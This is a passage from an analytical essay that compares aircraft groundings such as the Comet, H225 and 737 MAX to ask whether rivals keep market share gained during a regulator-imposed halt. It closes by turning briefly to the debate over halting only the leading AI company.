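The circumstances in 2017 were different from those in 2012. Everyone had survived the two ditchings in 2012, and engineers had identified the broken shaft and redesigned it. The 2016 crash killed everyone on board, and it resembled a 2009 accident in which the gearbox of an earlier Super Puma model failed, killing 16 people off Scotland. Another Super Puma had crashed near Shetland in 2013, killing four. Investigators attributed that crash to pilots who had failed to monitor their instruments, but many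 workers still saw it as part of the helicopter's safety record.

The technical explanation was also less reassuring. Investigators knew that a gear had broken from fatigue, but the crack had grown mostly below the surface and set off no warning. They published their final report in July 2018, a year after the British and Norwegian authorities had cleared the type, and still could not fully explain why the crack had started. Airbus had replaced one kind of gear with another, shortened how long parts could stay in service and required more frequent checks. These changes satisfied the regulators, but trade unions representing offshore workers still opposed the helicopter's return.

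Offshore workers had more influence over the choice of aircraft than airline passengers usually do, because they flew in the same helicopters repeatedly and had unions to represent them. Their employers, who paid for the flights, also had to worry about staff refusing to board. Statoil, Norway's state-controlled oil company, said in 2017 that it had no plans to use the type again.

This mattered more because the oil companies did not need the H225. In 2012 oil cost more than $100 a barrel and large helicopters were scarce. By early 2016 the price had fallen below $30, companies had cut back their flights, and operators had idle S-92s. CHC, which operated the helicopter that crashed, filed for bankruptcy less than a week after the accident, which allowed it to hand back leased aircraft it no longer wanted. Switching to the S-92 was therefore unusually easy, and returning to the H225 would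 have meant paying to restore aircraft and retrain crews for a type that customers disliked.

The S-92 was still the main heavy helicopter in North Sea oil work in July 2022, five years after the last bans ended. Bristow Norway, one of the country's main offshore operators, has a fleet of 24, all S-92s. This is the clearest case of a rival keeping what it gained from a halt, but the gain was limited. The S-92 was probably already the more common of the two in oil work, in which case the halt widened its lead. Sikorsky also sold few new S-92s in those years, because operators mostly used ones they already had, so it got little of the new production that usually comes with market leadership.

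Airbus kept some of the business because some operators bought its smaller H175, which competes with the Italian-built Leonardo AW189. Many of the unwanted H225s went to other work, such as firefighting, and Ukraine's interior ministry agreed in 2018 to buy 21 of them.

### The eight cases compared

Each halt's length in the table runs from its start to the type's clearance or return to service. For the Comet, the five years begin with the redesigned Comet 4.

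| Type | Halt | Rival on sale | What happened to orders | Leader five years after return | Did the halt move the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Constellation | July–August 1946, 6 weeks | Douglas DC-4, with the DC-6 on order | Lockheed kept selling improved versions | Douglas | No |
| Douglas DC-6 | November 1947–March 1948, 4 months | Lockheed Constellation | Main customers stayed | Douglas | No |
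| Martin 2-0-2 | From August 1948, under 8 months | Convair 240 | Most cancellations came before the crash | Convair | Probably not |
| de Havilland Comet | April 1954–October 1958, 54 months | Propeller airliners, then the Boeing 707 | Most foreign customers left | Boeing | It ended the Comet's head start, but the 707 was the likelier winner anyway |
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 | June–July 1979, 37 days | Lockheed L-1011, Boeing 747, Airbus A300 | Few new airline orders | Boeing | Probably not |
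| Boeing 787 | January–April 2013, just over 3 months | Airbus A330, with the A350 on order | 182 net orders in 2013 | Boeing | No |
| Airbus H225 | April 2016–July 2017, 14 months | Sikorsky S-92 | North Sea oil operators gave up the type | Sikorsky | It probably widened an existing lead |
| Boeing 737 MAX | March 2019–November 2020, 20 months | Airbus A320neo | Heavy losses in 2019–2020, then recovery | Airbus on deliveries and backlog, Boeing on net orders | Yes in 2019, but its effect by 2025 is disputed |

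Longer halts generally seem to have helped rivals more. The Constellation, DC-6, DC-10 and 787 were out of service for about four months or less, and none of these halts seems to have given a rival the lead. The Comet, H225 and MAX were out of service for more than a year, and each halt probably helped a rival for some time afterwards.

It is harder to say that the length of a halt itself drove customers away. A weak cabin or gearbox takes longer to fix than a badly placed fuel vent and leaves more doubt afterwards, so a long halt may partly be a sign of a fault that would have driven them away anyway. Operators forgave the H225 a nine-month halt but not a 14-month one. The extra five months seem less important than the deaths, the unexplained crack and the idle S-92s.

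The rival's strength before the halt matters at least as much. Convair had the better aircraft before Martin's wing failed, Boeing was building the 707 before the Comets broke up, airlines had ordered the 767 before the Chicago crash, and the A320neo had outsold the MAX before 2019. These cases support the view that groundings mostly reveal that the halted firm was already losing to its rival. The 787, by contrast, was newer than the A330 and available sooner than the A350, and it kept its customers even though nobody had fully explained its battery failures.

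These cases also give some support to the idea that a rival gains only what it can supply, but ample supply was not enough for a rival to keep its new customers. Airlines went back to the Constellation even though they could get plenty of DC-4s in 1946. Oil companies, which could get plenty of S-92s in 2016, stayed with them because they did the same job as the grounded helicopters and passengers preferred them.

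Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since several tend to occur together. Each case also had other causes: surplus military aircraft in the 1940s, expensive fuel in 1979, cheap oil in 2016 and a pandemic in 2020. The measures of leadership also differ, with the H225 result based on which helicopters operators flew and the others mostly on what manufacturers sold.

The choice of cases is another weakness. These eight are well known, and people are more likely to remember a grounding that ended a famous aircraft's career than one that was lifted with little notice. The table omits at least one earlier grounding. After a crash in Kansas in 1931, the Department of Commerce grounded Fokker's three-engined airliners of 1929, as Time noted in its report on the Constellation. A complete list would probably contain more short halts with little commercial effect, so lasting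 transfers would look rarer than they do here.

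## What makes a rival's gain last

The eight groundings differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why some rivals kept their gains and others lost them. Considering the possible causes one at a time helps, because economists have studied most of them in markets where no regulator had halted a company.

### The length of the halt against the size of the gap

Suppose that a leader is g months ahead, meaning that its rival needs g months of normal work to reach the point where the leader stands now. A regulator stops the leader for h months. Meanwhile the rival advances at a share s of its usual pace, so s is 1 if the halt makes no difference to its work and 0.5 if it slows to half speed. When the halt ends, the leader's remaining lead in months is

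g − s·h

A negative result means that the rival has moved ahead.

In the example of the two invented manufacturers, Alder's new aircraft is 12 months ahead of Birch's. A grounding stops Alder for 8 months while Birch works at three-quarters of its usual pace. Birch makes 6 months of progress, so Alder still leads by 6. The two draw level if the halt lasts g/s months, where g is the initial gap and s is Birch's pace as a share of its usual pace, which gives 16 months here. After a 20-month halt, Birch is 3 months ahead. For the Comet, the gap was about 54.5 months and the halt lasted almost 54. With Boeing working at full pace, the same calculation gives the 22 days by which the Comet 4 beat the 707 into service.

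The share s is the hardest term to estimate. A rival that learns by copying the leader may slow down when the leader produces nothing new to copy. Copying is often cheap and quick. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012), a review of research on early market entrants, cites a 1981 finding by the economist Edwin Mansfield that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the original cost and duplicated 60% of them within four years. A rival may also slow down because it feels less pressure, as Douglas perhaps did after the Comet crashes. But s could exceed 1 if the rival hires the halted firm's engineers or raises money more easily.

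The formula also assumes that the halted firm makes no progress, which is rarely true in a grounding. Boeing could work on redesigning the MAX the whole time it was grounded. If Alder kept working at a quarter of its normal pace, Birch would gain only half a month on it each month, and after 8 months Alder would lead by 8 months instead of 6.

Even with the right numbers, the formula gives only a lead in months, which is just part of what decides sales. It leaves out product quality, which matters because the DC-8 outsold the Comet 4 despite arriving almost a year later. It also leaves out buyers' trust. The H225 stayed out of North Sea oil work after regulators had cleared it because buyers didn't trust it. Nor does the formula cover what happens after the halt ends. The halted firm might catch up by adding staff and studying its rival's product, or fall further behind because regulators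 check its work more slowly, as happened with the MAX 10. The formula is therefore more useful for a race to bring out a new product, such as the first jets or the next AI model, than for a contest between two aircraft already on sale.

Lieberman and Montgomery report some evidence that pioneers generally gain more market share the longer they have a market to themselves. They also cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before competitors appeared fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–1986. A 20-month halt, the length of the MAX grounding, would use up about 5% of the older lead and about half of the newer one.

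### Customers the rival cannot supply

A rival can be level with the halted firm, or ahead of it, and still have little or nothing to sell. Suppose Birch builds 600 aircraft a year and has already promised 570 of each year's output. If Alder's aircraft are grounded for two years, Birch has only 60 free slots during the grounding, whether 100 or 1,000 of Alder's customers want to switch. The rest can join the back of Birch's queue, but Alder will probably be delivering again before their turn comes.

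Airbus was close to this position in 2019, with few A320neo slots open before about 2024. Its newer products have the same problem. The long-range A321XLR has no close Boeing equivalent, but delivery of United's first of 50 slipped by a year to summer 2026, according to Live and Let's Fly's *United's Airbus A321XLRs Delayed*. The Flying Engineer, an aviation blog, says the queue runs into the 2030s. When spare aircraft are available, customers can switch at once, as H225 operators with idle S-92s did.

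A halt can hurt the leader even when its rivals' order books are full. Airlines plan fleets a decade ahead, and some will accept a late slot from a maker they trust more. A rival that cannot build more may also spend the money from higher prices on its next aircraft. Given time, it can expand production, but a new line takes years to pay for itself. A halt that everyone expects to end is therefore a poor reason to build one, unless the rival believes that customers will stay after the halted aircraft comes back.

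### What it costs an airline to switch

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. Lieberman and Montgomery include in this staff training, supporting products, the work of approving a new supplier and the knowledge a buyer gains from using one company's product.

Airlines face all of these. A pilot who flies older 737s needs only a short course to fly the MAX, but moving to the A320 requires a new type rating, a qualification that takes weeks of study and simulator sessions. Mechanics also need new training, and the airline has to stock a second set of spare parts. Mixed fleets are less flexible too, because a spare A320 and its reserve crew cannot easily replace a 737 and its crew at short notice. An airline with 100 identical aircraft might keep three in reserve, while one with 50 of each type might need two of each. These costs are highest per aircraft when the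 second fleet is small, so replacing a few delayed 737s with Airbuses is not worth the expense.

Switching costs at first help the halted firm keep its customers. Once a customer leaves, they help the rival keep that customer, because going back would mean paying for retraining again. High switching costs should therefore make transfers rarer but longer-lasting. The MAX grounding fits the prediction of rarer transfers fairly well, since Flyadeal and Qantas, which did choose Airbus, already had ties to the A320 that made switching cheaper.

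*Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2004) offers evidence on how readily airlines switch manufacturers when it looks worthwhile. The paper uses prices and sales of long-haul aircraft to estimate how buyers choose between models, then simulates the arrival of the Airbus A380, a very large airliner then in development. In the simulation, the A380 could take up to 14.8 percentage points of market share from the Boeing 747 in the long-range segment, depending on the discounts Airbus offered, and even more from Airbus's own long-haul models.

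In the simulation, many airlines switched manufacturers for the right aircraft and price, but the new aircraft took much of its business from its own maker's range. The estimate is only loosely relevant to a grounding because it concerns large aircraft, simulates the addition of a new product rather than the removal of an existing one, and has no separate term for the cost of retraining. Airbus sold far fewer A380s than it had hoped and stopped building them in 2021.

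Many large airlines have also already paid to run two types, and some, like IAG, want two suppliers competing for their business. Such an airline can move its next order to Airbus during a halt, and the following one back to Boeing, without much trouble. Switching costs are highest for airlines that fly a single type, and those airlines are the least likely to leave.

### What a factory forgets

Aircraft become cheaper to build as workers gain experience. The usual way to describe this is a learning curve:

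y = a·Qᵇ

Here y is the labour hours needed for the latest aircraft, Q is the number of aircraft the factory has built so far, a is the hours the first one took, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the hours fall. A traditional rule for aircraft is that each doubling of Q cuts the hours by 20%, which makes b about −0.32. If the first aircraft takes a million hours, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000 and the eighth 512,000.

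In this equation Q can only rise, so a factory that closed for five years would need the same labour per aircraft when it reopened as when it closed. The economist Lanier Benkard tested that assumption with Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, the airliner that competed with the DC-10. When Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft went up, which the ordinary learning curve cannot explain.

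In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard replaced cumulative output (Q) with a stock of experience that shrinks over time. Each month the factory keeps about 96% of its experience and adds the newly built aircraft. After a year without production, it would have about 61% left. Layoffs are one likely cause of this loss, because workers take their knowledge with them and union seniority rules can move those who remain into unfamiliar jobs.

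A factory that builds at a steady rate and loses 4% of its experience each month settles at a level of experience equal to 25 months of production, where the monthly loss equals the monthly output. Work done long ago adds little to that total. If production stops completely, the factory loses half its experience in about 17 months. On the 20% curve, where each doubling of experience cuts labour per aircraft by 20%, it then needs 25% more labour for each aircraft.

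Boeing's MAX line was shut for about four and a half months in 2020. On these figures, it would have lost about 17% of its experience, raising the labour needed for each aircraft by about 6%. A full year's shutdown would have raised that labour by about 17%. The actual loss of experience was probably larger than these figures imply, because Boeing restarted slowly and many experienced workers had left. Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost included the expense of slower production afterwards, but much of that expense would come from spreading the factory's fixed costs over fewer aircraft a year.

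De Havilland had built only 21 Comet 1s, so it had less experience to forget, but it lost the chance to gain more. On the traditional learning curve, building the 44 Comets on order in April 1954 would have cut the labour for each aircraft by about 30%. That overestimates the saving, because the Comet 2 and 3 differed from the Comet 1 and some of the workers' skill would not have carried over.

Forgetting is a weaker explanation for lost market share than it appears from these numbers. A grounding doesn't necessarily stop production, and researchers have looked for forgetting on some production lines other than Lockheed's without finding it. Higher costs also don't automatically raise prices. Lockheed sold nearly every L-1011 for less than the cost of its labour and materials, and lost about $2.5 billion. The extra cost hurts the manufacturer's finances first, and customers notice only if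 the manufacturer raises prices, delivers late or runs out of money.

The rival has to build more aircraft to benefit from the same learning effect. Airbus hardly increased production in 2019, and a year later it cut production by a third. If it had stayed at that lower rate, it would eventually have needed about 14% more labour for each aircraft. The pandemic caused both companies to lose some of what they had learned from production.

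### Boeing's missing aircraft

A halt can also cause a company to lose its next product. Before the MAX crashes, Boeing was planning the New Midsize Airplane (NMA), a design with 220 to 270 seats for routes between those of the 737 and Boeing's long-haul aircraft. Boeing began serious work on it in 2015, and by early 2019 a decision to launch it seemed close.

Then regulators grounded the MAX. *Boeing CEO Plots Course for Next Plane in Biggest Test After Max* (Johnsson, 2020) reports that Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, put off the main decisions on the NMA, including the choice of engines. His successor, Dave Calhoun, took over in January 2020 and within days ordered the company to start again. Arab News' *Boeing's new CEO orders rethink on key jetliner project* put the value of the shelved plans at $15–20 billion, about as much as the $18.6 billion Boeing expected the grounding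 to cost.

Airbus launched the A321XLR in June 2019, three months into the grounding. The plane can fly 4,700 nautical miles, far enough to cross the Atlantic. Its first customer, Air Lease, ordered 27. Fortune (2019) described Airbus as having beaten Boeing to market with a plane for middle-distance routes. According to AirInsight, the A321XLR had more than 450 orders by August 2020, when the MAX was still grounded, and Boeing had no current competitor to it.

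Calhoun gave a different explanation for shelving the NMA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Heads Back to Drawing Board on NMA* quoted him as telling reporters that the change was "not so much MAX related", because the competition had changed since the project began. HeraldNet's *Could it be a 737 replacement* quoted him as saying that the rethink was meant to "refresh" the project, not delay it. He also planned to leave the next aircraft to a small team of technical experts, so in principle the two jobs did not conflict.

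Boeing's chief executive had reasons to play down the damage from the crisis, as 2019 had brought the company its first annual loss since 1997. He also told reporters, "I'm all about the Max." But he was probably right that the NMA had other problems. Boeing had studied it for four years before the grounding without committing to it, which suggests that the business case was never easy. One of the changes in the competition was the A321XLR, which Airbus could not have designed in the three months after the grounding. It was a longer-range version of an aircraft already in production, so Airbus would almost certainly have launched it anyway. The grounding most likely delayed or prevented Boeing's response.

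That answer may have been worth less than the early orders implied. Airbus (2026) reported over 500 A321XLR orders at the end of March 2026, not many more than in August 2020. AirInsight's *Airbus A321XLR* counts 612 firm orders but still calls it a niche aircraft and expects more customers to change their orders. Five hundred aircraft is about 6% of Airbus's backlog at the end of 2025. The NMA would have been larger than the A321XLR and might have found customers of its own, but Boeing never offered it, so there are no orders to show how many.

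### Whether the first company into a market keeps it

A rival that can sell while the leader cannot temporarily has the same advantage as a company that enters a new market first. For decades, business schools taught that such pioneers tend to stay ahead. The evidence came mostly from surveys in which pioneers had market shares of around 30%.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found that those surveys covered only companies that had survived and relied on companies to say whether they had been pioneers. In the most widely used database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead read hundreds of articles and books, many written while the markets were forming, to find out who had sold each product first. They did this in detail for 36 kinds of product, from cameras to video games. They also identified the early leader in each market, the company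 with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | First company to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Later failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers in markets formed after the Second World War led for a median of five years. They did worst in durable goods, where 67% failed, probably because the technology changed more. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and an average of five years after them in the postwar markets. Golder and Tellis thought the early leaders succeeded because they were willing to spend heavily on building the market.

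The first jets followed much the same pattern. De Havilland was the pioneer, and Boeing entered six and a half years later with a larger aircraft, around the time airlines began buying jets in quantity. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002) offers a likely reason. It found that pioneers did better in markets where buyers wanted variety, and worse where buyers cared more about quality or where later entrants could use better technology. Airlines fly different routes, but all want a lower cost per seat.

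Lieberman and Montgomery are less dismissive of pioneers and accept that early entrants often win a larger market share. They name four things that can help pioneers keep it: technology that others cannot copy, scarce resources secured early, switching costs, and products that become more useful as more people use them. These advantages tend to fade, though. Pioneers in one set of data were more profitable than later entrants for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They also argue that successful pioneers may simply have been better companies, in which case arriving early did not cause their success. Likewise, rivals that led after a grounding may have done so because they were better companies, not because of the grounding.

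Lieberman and Montgomery disagree with Golder and Tellis about where one market ends and another begins. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. Jet airliners can be divided in a similar way. De Havilland was first in the market as a whole with the Comet, but Boeing was first with jets big enough to be cheap to run on the busiest Atlantic routes, so the pioneer won if those larger jets are counted as a separate market.

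By 2026 Lieberman had concluded that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as he told UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The article also describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies by Jaime Gomez and colleagues, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. A rival that gains from a halt may likewise struggle to keep its advantage in the next generation of products, unless it uses the time and money to build a better one. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, found that late entrants with innovative products could grow faster than the pioneer and slow the pioneer's growth, while late entrants without them did worse than the pioneer.

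Most of this research concerns products with far more buyers than airliners, so the percentages may not carry over. Golder and Tellis's early leaders still suggest why timing might matter. In 1954 almost every airline had yet to choose its first jet, so Boeing could compete for nearly all of them. By early 2019 airlines had ordered about 11,500 A320neos and MAXs, and most of the customers Airbus might have won had already chosen.

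## Whether rivals gain from a halt or are hurt by it

A crash can frighten customers away from a whole industry, which hurts the halted firm's rivals too. After the Comets broke up, airlines might have distrusted every jet, including Boeing's. Airlines kept ordering propeller aircraft from Douglas in early 1955, and none ordered an American jet until that October. The reason may have been fear of jets, or only that no American jet would be ready for years.

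When a firm's product is halted, its customers may switch to a close substitute and raise a rival's profits, which economists call the competitive effect. The rival is hurt if customers distrust every product of the same kind and regulators and insurers raise costs for every maker, which is called the contagion effect. Both can happen at once, so how a rival fares overall usually shows only which effect was larger.

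### How an event study works

Most of the evidence comes from share prices. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so a sudden change after a crash is a rough estimate of what the crash will cost a company or bring it. An event study tries to separate that change from the share's ordinary movement with the market. The researcher first uses the days before the event to estimate how the share normally behaves:

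expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose Birch's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator grounds Alder's aircraft, the market falls by 1% and Birch's shares rise by 2%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is +3.2%.

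That figure reflects investors' expectations, not orders. Airbus's shares could rise after a Boeing accident because investors expect Airbus to charge more, even if it cannot build more aircraft. An event study also counts the effect of any other company news from the same days as part of the accident's effect.

### Recalled cars and withdrawn drugs

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. Shareholders of the recalling companies lost more than the recalls themselves could have cost. Competitors' shares also fell, so contagion seemed to outweigh any gain from customers switching to them.

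Later research weakened the result for cars. Car makers' shares tended to recover about a week after a recall. The remaining losses were mostly in 1977–78, when regulators enforced the rules vigorously, or at Chrysler, which was financially vulnerable. Strict enforcement might also explain why competitors suffered, since investors would then see a recall at one company as a sign that others could be next.

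*Product Recalls and Security Prices* covered 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. It found that rivals' shares rose around the announcement, though the effects varied by industry. A sample this broad probably includes many products whose defects had no bearing on competing products, which would make gains for rivals more likely.

*Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) used a US survey of medical spending to study withdrawals in six classes of drug between 1997 and 2001. The results varied, but there was more evidence that a withdrawal hurt the remaining drugs in its class than that it helped them. In earlier work on the diet-drug combination fen-phen, however, Cawley and Rizzo found that total use of the remaining diet drugs rose after the withdrawal, even though more patients stopped taking them.

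Both effects evidently occurred with diet drugs. Some patients stopped taking them out of fear, while others needed a replacement for the drug they had lost. The balance depends partly on whether customers can do without the product. A patient can often stop taking a drug or choose one from another class, but an airline that distrusts the 737 still needs airliners. Contagion should therefore be weaker among aircraft makers than among drug companies, unless passengers stop flying.

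### Crashes, airlines and the DC-10

Airlines that compete on the same routes offer a way to measure both effects at once. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, examined the shares of airlines that had not crashed and measured how far each one's market overlapped with that of the airline that had. In simplified form, they estimated:

abnormal return = a + b × overlap

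The constant a is the effect on every other airline, including those that share no routes with the one that crashed. A negative a means contagion, and a positive b means close competitors do better than distant ones. If a were −1% and b were 3%, an airline with no overlap would lose 1%, while one with 50% overlap would gain 0.5%. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects, so a study of only the average competitor could have missed them.

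Ho and colleagues found that rival airlines gained somewhat after crashes with few deaths but lost value after major disasters (described in Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025, *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*). This is probably because a major disaster gets far more news coverage and makes people afraid of flying in general.

For aircraft makers, the cause of the crash seems to matter more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of the loss, which suggests investors also expected customers to react. *Market forces and aircraft safety*, a thesis from the same period, followed the shares of all three American airliner makers after three crashes and also found that the effects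 varied with the cause.

The 1979 DC-10 grounding took 138 aircraft out of service at eight US airlines, by The Air Current's count. Time reported that McDonnell Douglas shares fell from $28.25 to $20.88 after the Chicago crash, a 26% drop that isn't adjusted for the wider market. In *The Relationship Between the Equity Return Levels of Airline Companies*, Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989) found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they had, rather than marking them all down equally.

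Passengers soon went back to the DC-10. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many travellers had moved to other aircraft types, correcting for other changes that could have affected traffic. They could detect no resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after the accident. Lasting passenger fear therefore explains the DC-10's decline less well than the airlines' move to twin-engined aircraft does.

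### Airbus's shares after Boeing's accidents

On 12 March 2019, as governments grounded the MAX, Boeing's shares finished their largest two-day fall in almost a decade, according to Jasper and Johnsson (2019). The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that Airbus shares reached a record €114.58 the same day. These prices suggest that Airbus gained at Boeing's expense, but they also reflect movements in the wider market.

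*The 2018/19 Boeing 737 Max crashes* (Witting, 2020), a master's thesis, used an event study that included Airbus and found negative reactions among both airlines and manufacturers. This could mean that contagion hurt Airbus, but Boeing's losses could also have pulled down the manufacturers' average.

Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021) found in *Guilt through association* that the second MAX crash hurt the shares of several airlines with all-Boeing fleets, including Southwest and Ryanair, while most airlines with mixed fleets showed no similar effect. Ryanair had 135 MAXs on order but had not received any, so investors were worried about its future fleet rather than grounded aircraft.

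The best measurements for manufacturers come from 2024. Cró and colleagues studied eight Boeing incidents, starting with the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout, in which nobody died. The table gives the average cumulative abnormal returns they found.

| | Day before to day after | Day before to five days after |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer | +2.50% | +3.64% |
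| All 55 airlines | −0.48% | −0.80% |
| 28 airlines with the most Boeing-heavy fleets | −1.47% | −2.21% |
| The other 27 airlines | +1.15% | +1.57% |

The average for all airlines was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Boeing's customers lost and other airlines gained. The gains for Airbus and Embraer point clearly towards the competitive effect. Airbus had little spare capacity, so investors may have expected higher prices and more orders for the 2030s rather than many more deliveries soon.

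These numbers are less precise than they look because four of the eight incidents fell between 1 and 11 March, so the longer measurement periods overlap and count some trading days more than once. The statistical tests allow for this, but the eight incidents still provide less information than eight widely spaced ones would. The results for the two groups of airlines imply an overall average of about −0.2% in the shorter period, not the −0.48% in the table.

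Manthey, Beyer and colleagues (2025) found in *The "Blowout Effect"* that, over five trading days after the door plug accident, Boeing lost 14.87%, Airbus gained 5.23%, and all nine US airlines in the sample fell, by an average of 7.23%. By contrast, Cró and colleagues found no significant loss among their 55 airlines after the same accident.

The samples explain part of the disagreement, because the larger one included many foreign airlines with few or no Boeing aircraft. The methods differ too. Manthey and colleagues subtracted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which in effect assumes that every share has a β of 1. On the last of their five days, Delta, which flew no MAXs, cut its profit forecast, and airline shares fell, including Delta's. Some of the apparent contagion was therefore probably a reaction to ordinary bad news about airline profits.

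A halt can also raise prices by making seats scarce, without changing anyone's trust. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, compared US routes by how much airlines had used the MAX on them before the grounding. Southwest, which had operated two-thirds of US MAX flights and had few spare aircraft, raised fares on its affected routes by 1.7%, or about $4. That was five times the increase in its operating costs. American and United had more spare aircraft, and their fares rose only in line with costs.

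The evidence suggests that a rival manufacturer gains when investors can blame the accident on one company. The evidence is weaker for disasters with many deaths, because nobody died in the 2024 incidents and Witting's result for 2019 is ambiguous. The risk of losses spreading to competitors is greater when they might share the fault, as AI companies might.

### What rivals learned from the Comet

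A rival can also learn from the halted firm's mistake. When the Comet inquiry reported in February 1955, any manufacturer could read how metal fatigue had destroyed the cabins and why de Havilland's tests and calculations had missed the danger. Boeing and Douglas got these lessons, which de Havilland and the British government had paid for, at almost no cost.

Boeing had already built its prototype and chosen a thicker cabin skin before the Comet's cabin split in a water-tank test. But its engineers were still changing the 707's fuselage after the Comet inquiry published its findings, because Boeing widened the cabin for American Airlines.

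Douglas had an even better opportunity to use the report's findings, because the DC-8 was still only a design eight months after the report.

It is harder to name a part of either aircraft that changed because of the inquiry. American engineers already knew that fatigue could destroy an airliner, since it had broken the wing of a Martin 2-0-2 in 1948. In 1956 US rules began to let manufacturers show that a structure was "fail-safe", or able to survive the failure of one major part. The 707 and the DC-8 followed this approach. The Comet crashes strengthened the case for it, but engineers had been developing the idea before the inquiry reported.

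John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers admitting that the same thing would have happened to one of them if the Comet had not come first. If so, the inquiry may have saved them from a similar disaster. But Cunningham had an obvious reason to remember the conversation that way, and Boeing, at least, seems to have been more cautious already, since it gave its jet a thicker skin.

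Airbus's response to the 787 grounding is a clearer example of a rival changing its design. In February 2013, a month after the grounding began, Airbus dropped lithium-ion batteries from its plans for the first A350s and returned to the older nickel-cadmium kind. It wanted to protect the A350's schedule and could make the change before it had delivered any A350s, whereas Boeing had to redesign the batteries of aircraft already in service.

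The same pattern appears in medical devices. In *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, Stern found that a company's own recalls slowed its development of new products, while its competitors' recalls sped it up. Companies may have learned from a competitor's fault or hurried to win its customers. Either way, the halted firm could lose part of its lead even if the halt were short.

### Whether buyers moved to something safer

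Whether the replacement is safer matters more to the public than who made it. Buyers who switch from a grounded aircraft avoid its known fault, but the replacement may have others. When oil companies gave up the H225 after its gearbox failed, they relied on the Sikorsky S-92. An S-92 had already crashed off Newfoundland in 2009 after losing its gearbox oil, killing 17 of the 18 people on board.

Part of the DC-10's danger came from the airline's maintenance shortcut of using a forklift for a job with a permitted error of a sixteenth of an inch, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. An airline that replaced its DC-10s but kept taking maintenance shortcuts would have kept part of the danger.

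During the MAX grounding, Southwest flew its older 737s more rather than replacing its MAXs with Airbuses. The older planes did not have the software that caused the crashes, so the grounding almost certainly made the flights they took over safer in 2019. It is less clear that an airline gained safety by choosing Airbus after the MAX returned, because by then Boeing had fixed the software and regulators had examined the aircraft unusually closely.

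Some travellers may also respond to a crash by driving. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports estimates for 60 US routes on which small commuter airlines had replaced jets. The risk was 0.60 deaths per million passenger trips by jet, 0.87 on the larger commuter airlines and between 1.9 and 2.3 by car. A passenger who drove one of these routes instead of taking a safe jet would have roughly tripled the risk. The $4 increase in Southwest's fares probably led few people to drive, but fear after a major crash might have a larger effect.

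Losing money might also make some airlines less safe. In Rose's study of 35 US airlines, an operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with a fatal accident rate more than 15% lower the following year. The link seemed strongest at small and medium-sized airlines. A long grounding could therefore increase the risk on an airline's other aircraft, although this evidence is about profits in general, not groundings.

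To find out whether switching made people safer, researchers would need accident rates for the aircraft that buyers switched to, on similar routes, and for the grounded type before and after its repair. Reservation records could show which passengers switched. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used such records from travel agencies in five states after another DC-10 crash in 1989.

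The main difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare. Suppose an aircraft type averages one fatal crash per five million flights and makes a million flights a year. It has a 37% chance of going five years without a fatal crash. A type that is twice as safe has a 61% chance. Five clean years would be only weak evidence that buyers had chosen the safer aircraft.

A very dangerous fault is much easier to detect. If the true rate were one crash per five million flights, the chance of two or more crashes in the first half million would be only about one in 200. So crash records can justify grounding a type long before they can show whether its replacement is safer. To compare the two, researchers would probably have to use more common warning signs, such as engine shutdowns in flight, which would miss a fault like the Comet's that gave almost no warning.

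## The views on halting only the leading AI company

The main dispute about stopping a single AI company is also whether customers end up with something safer. If the leader stops, a less cautious competitor may take its place, and many people in the industry say this is why no company should stop alone. Others think that a leader can slow down by itself without losing too much, that a halt works only if it binds everyone, or that slowing the largest companies would protect them from challengers.

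Few of these people discuss a government order that stops only the leader. They mostly have in mind a company that stops by choice, or a rule for the whole industry. Their arguments largely apply to such an order too, because a rival gets the same chance to catch up either way. But unlike a company under an order, one that stopped voluntarily can start again when a rival gets close.

### Stopping only if the others stop

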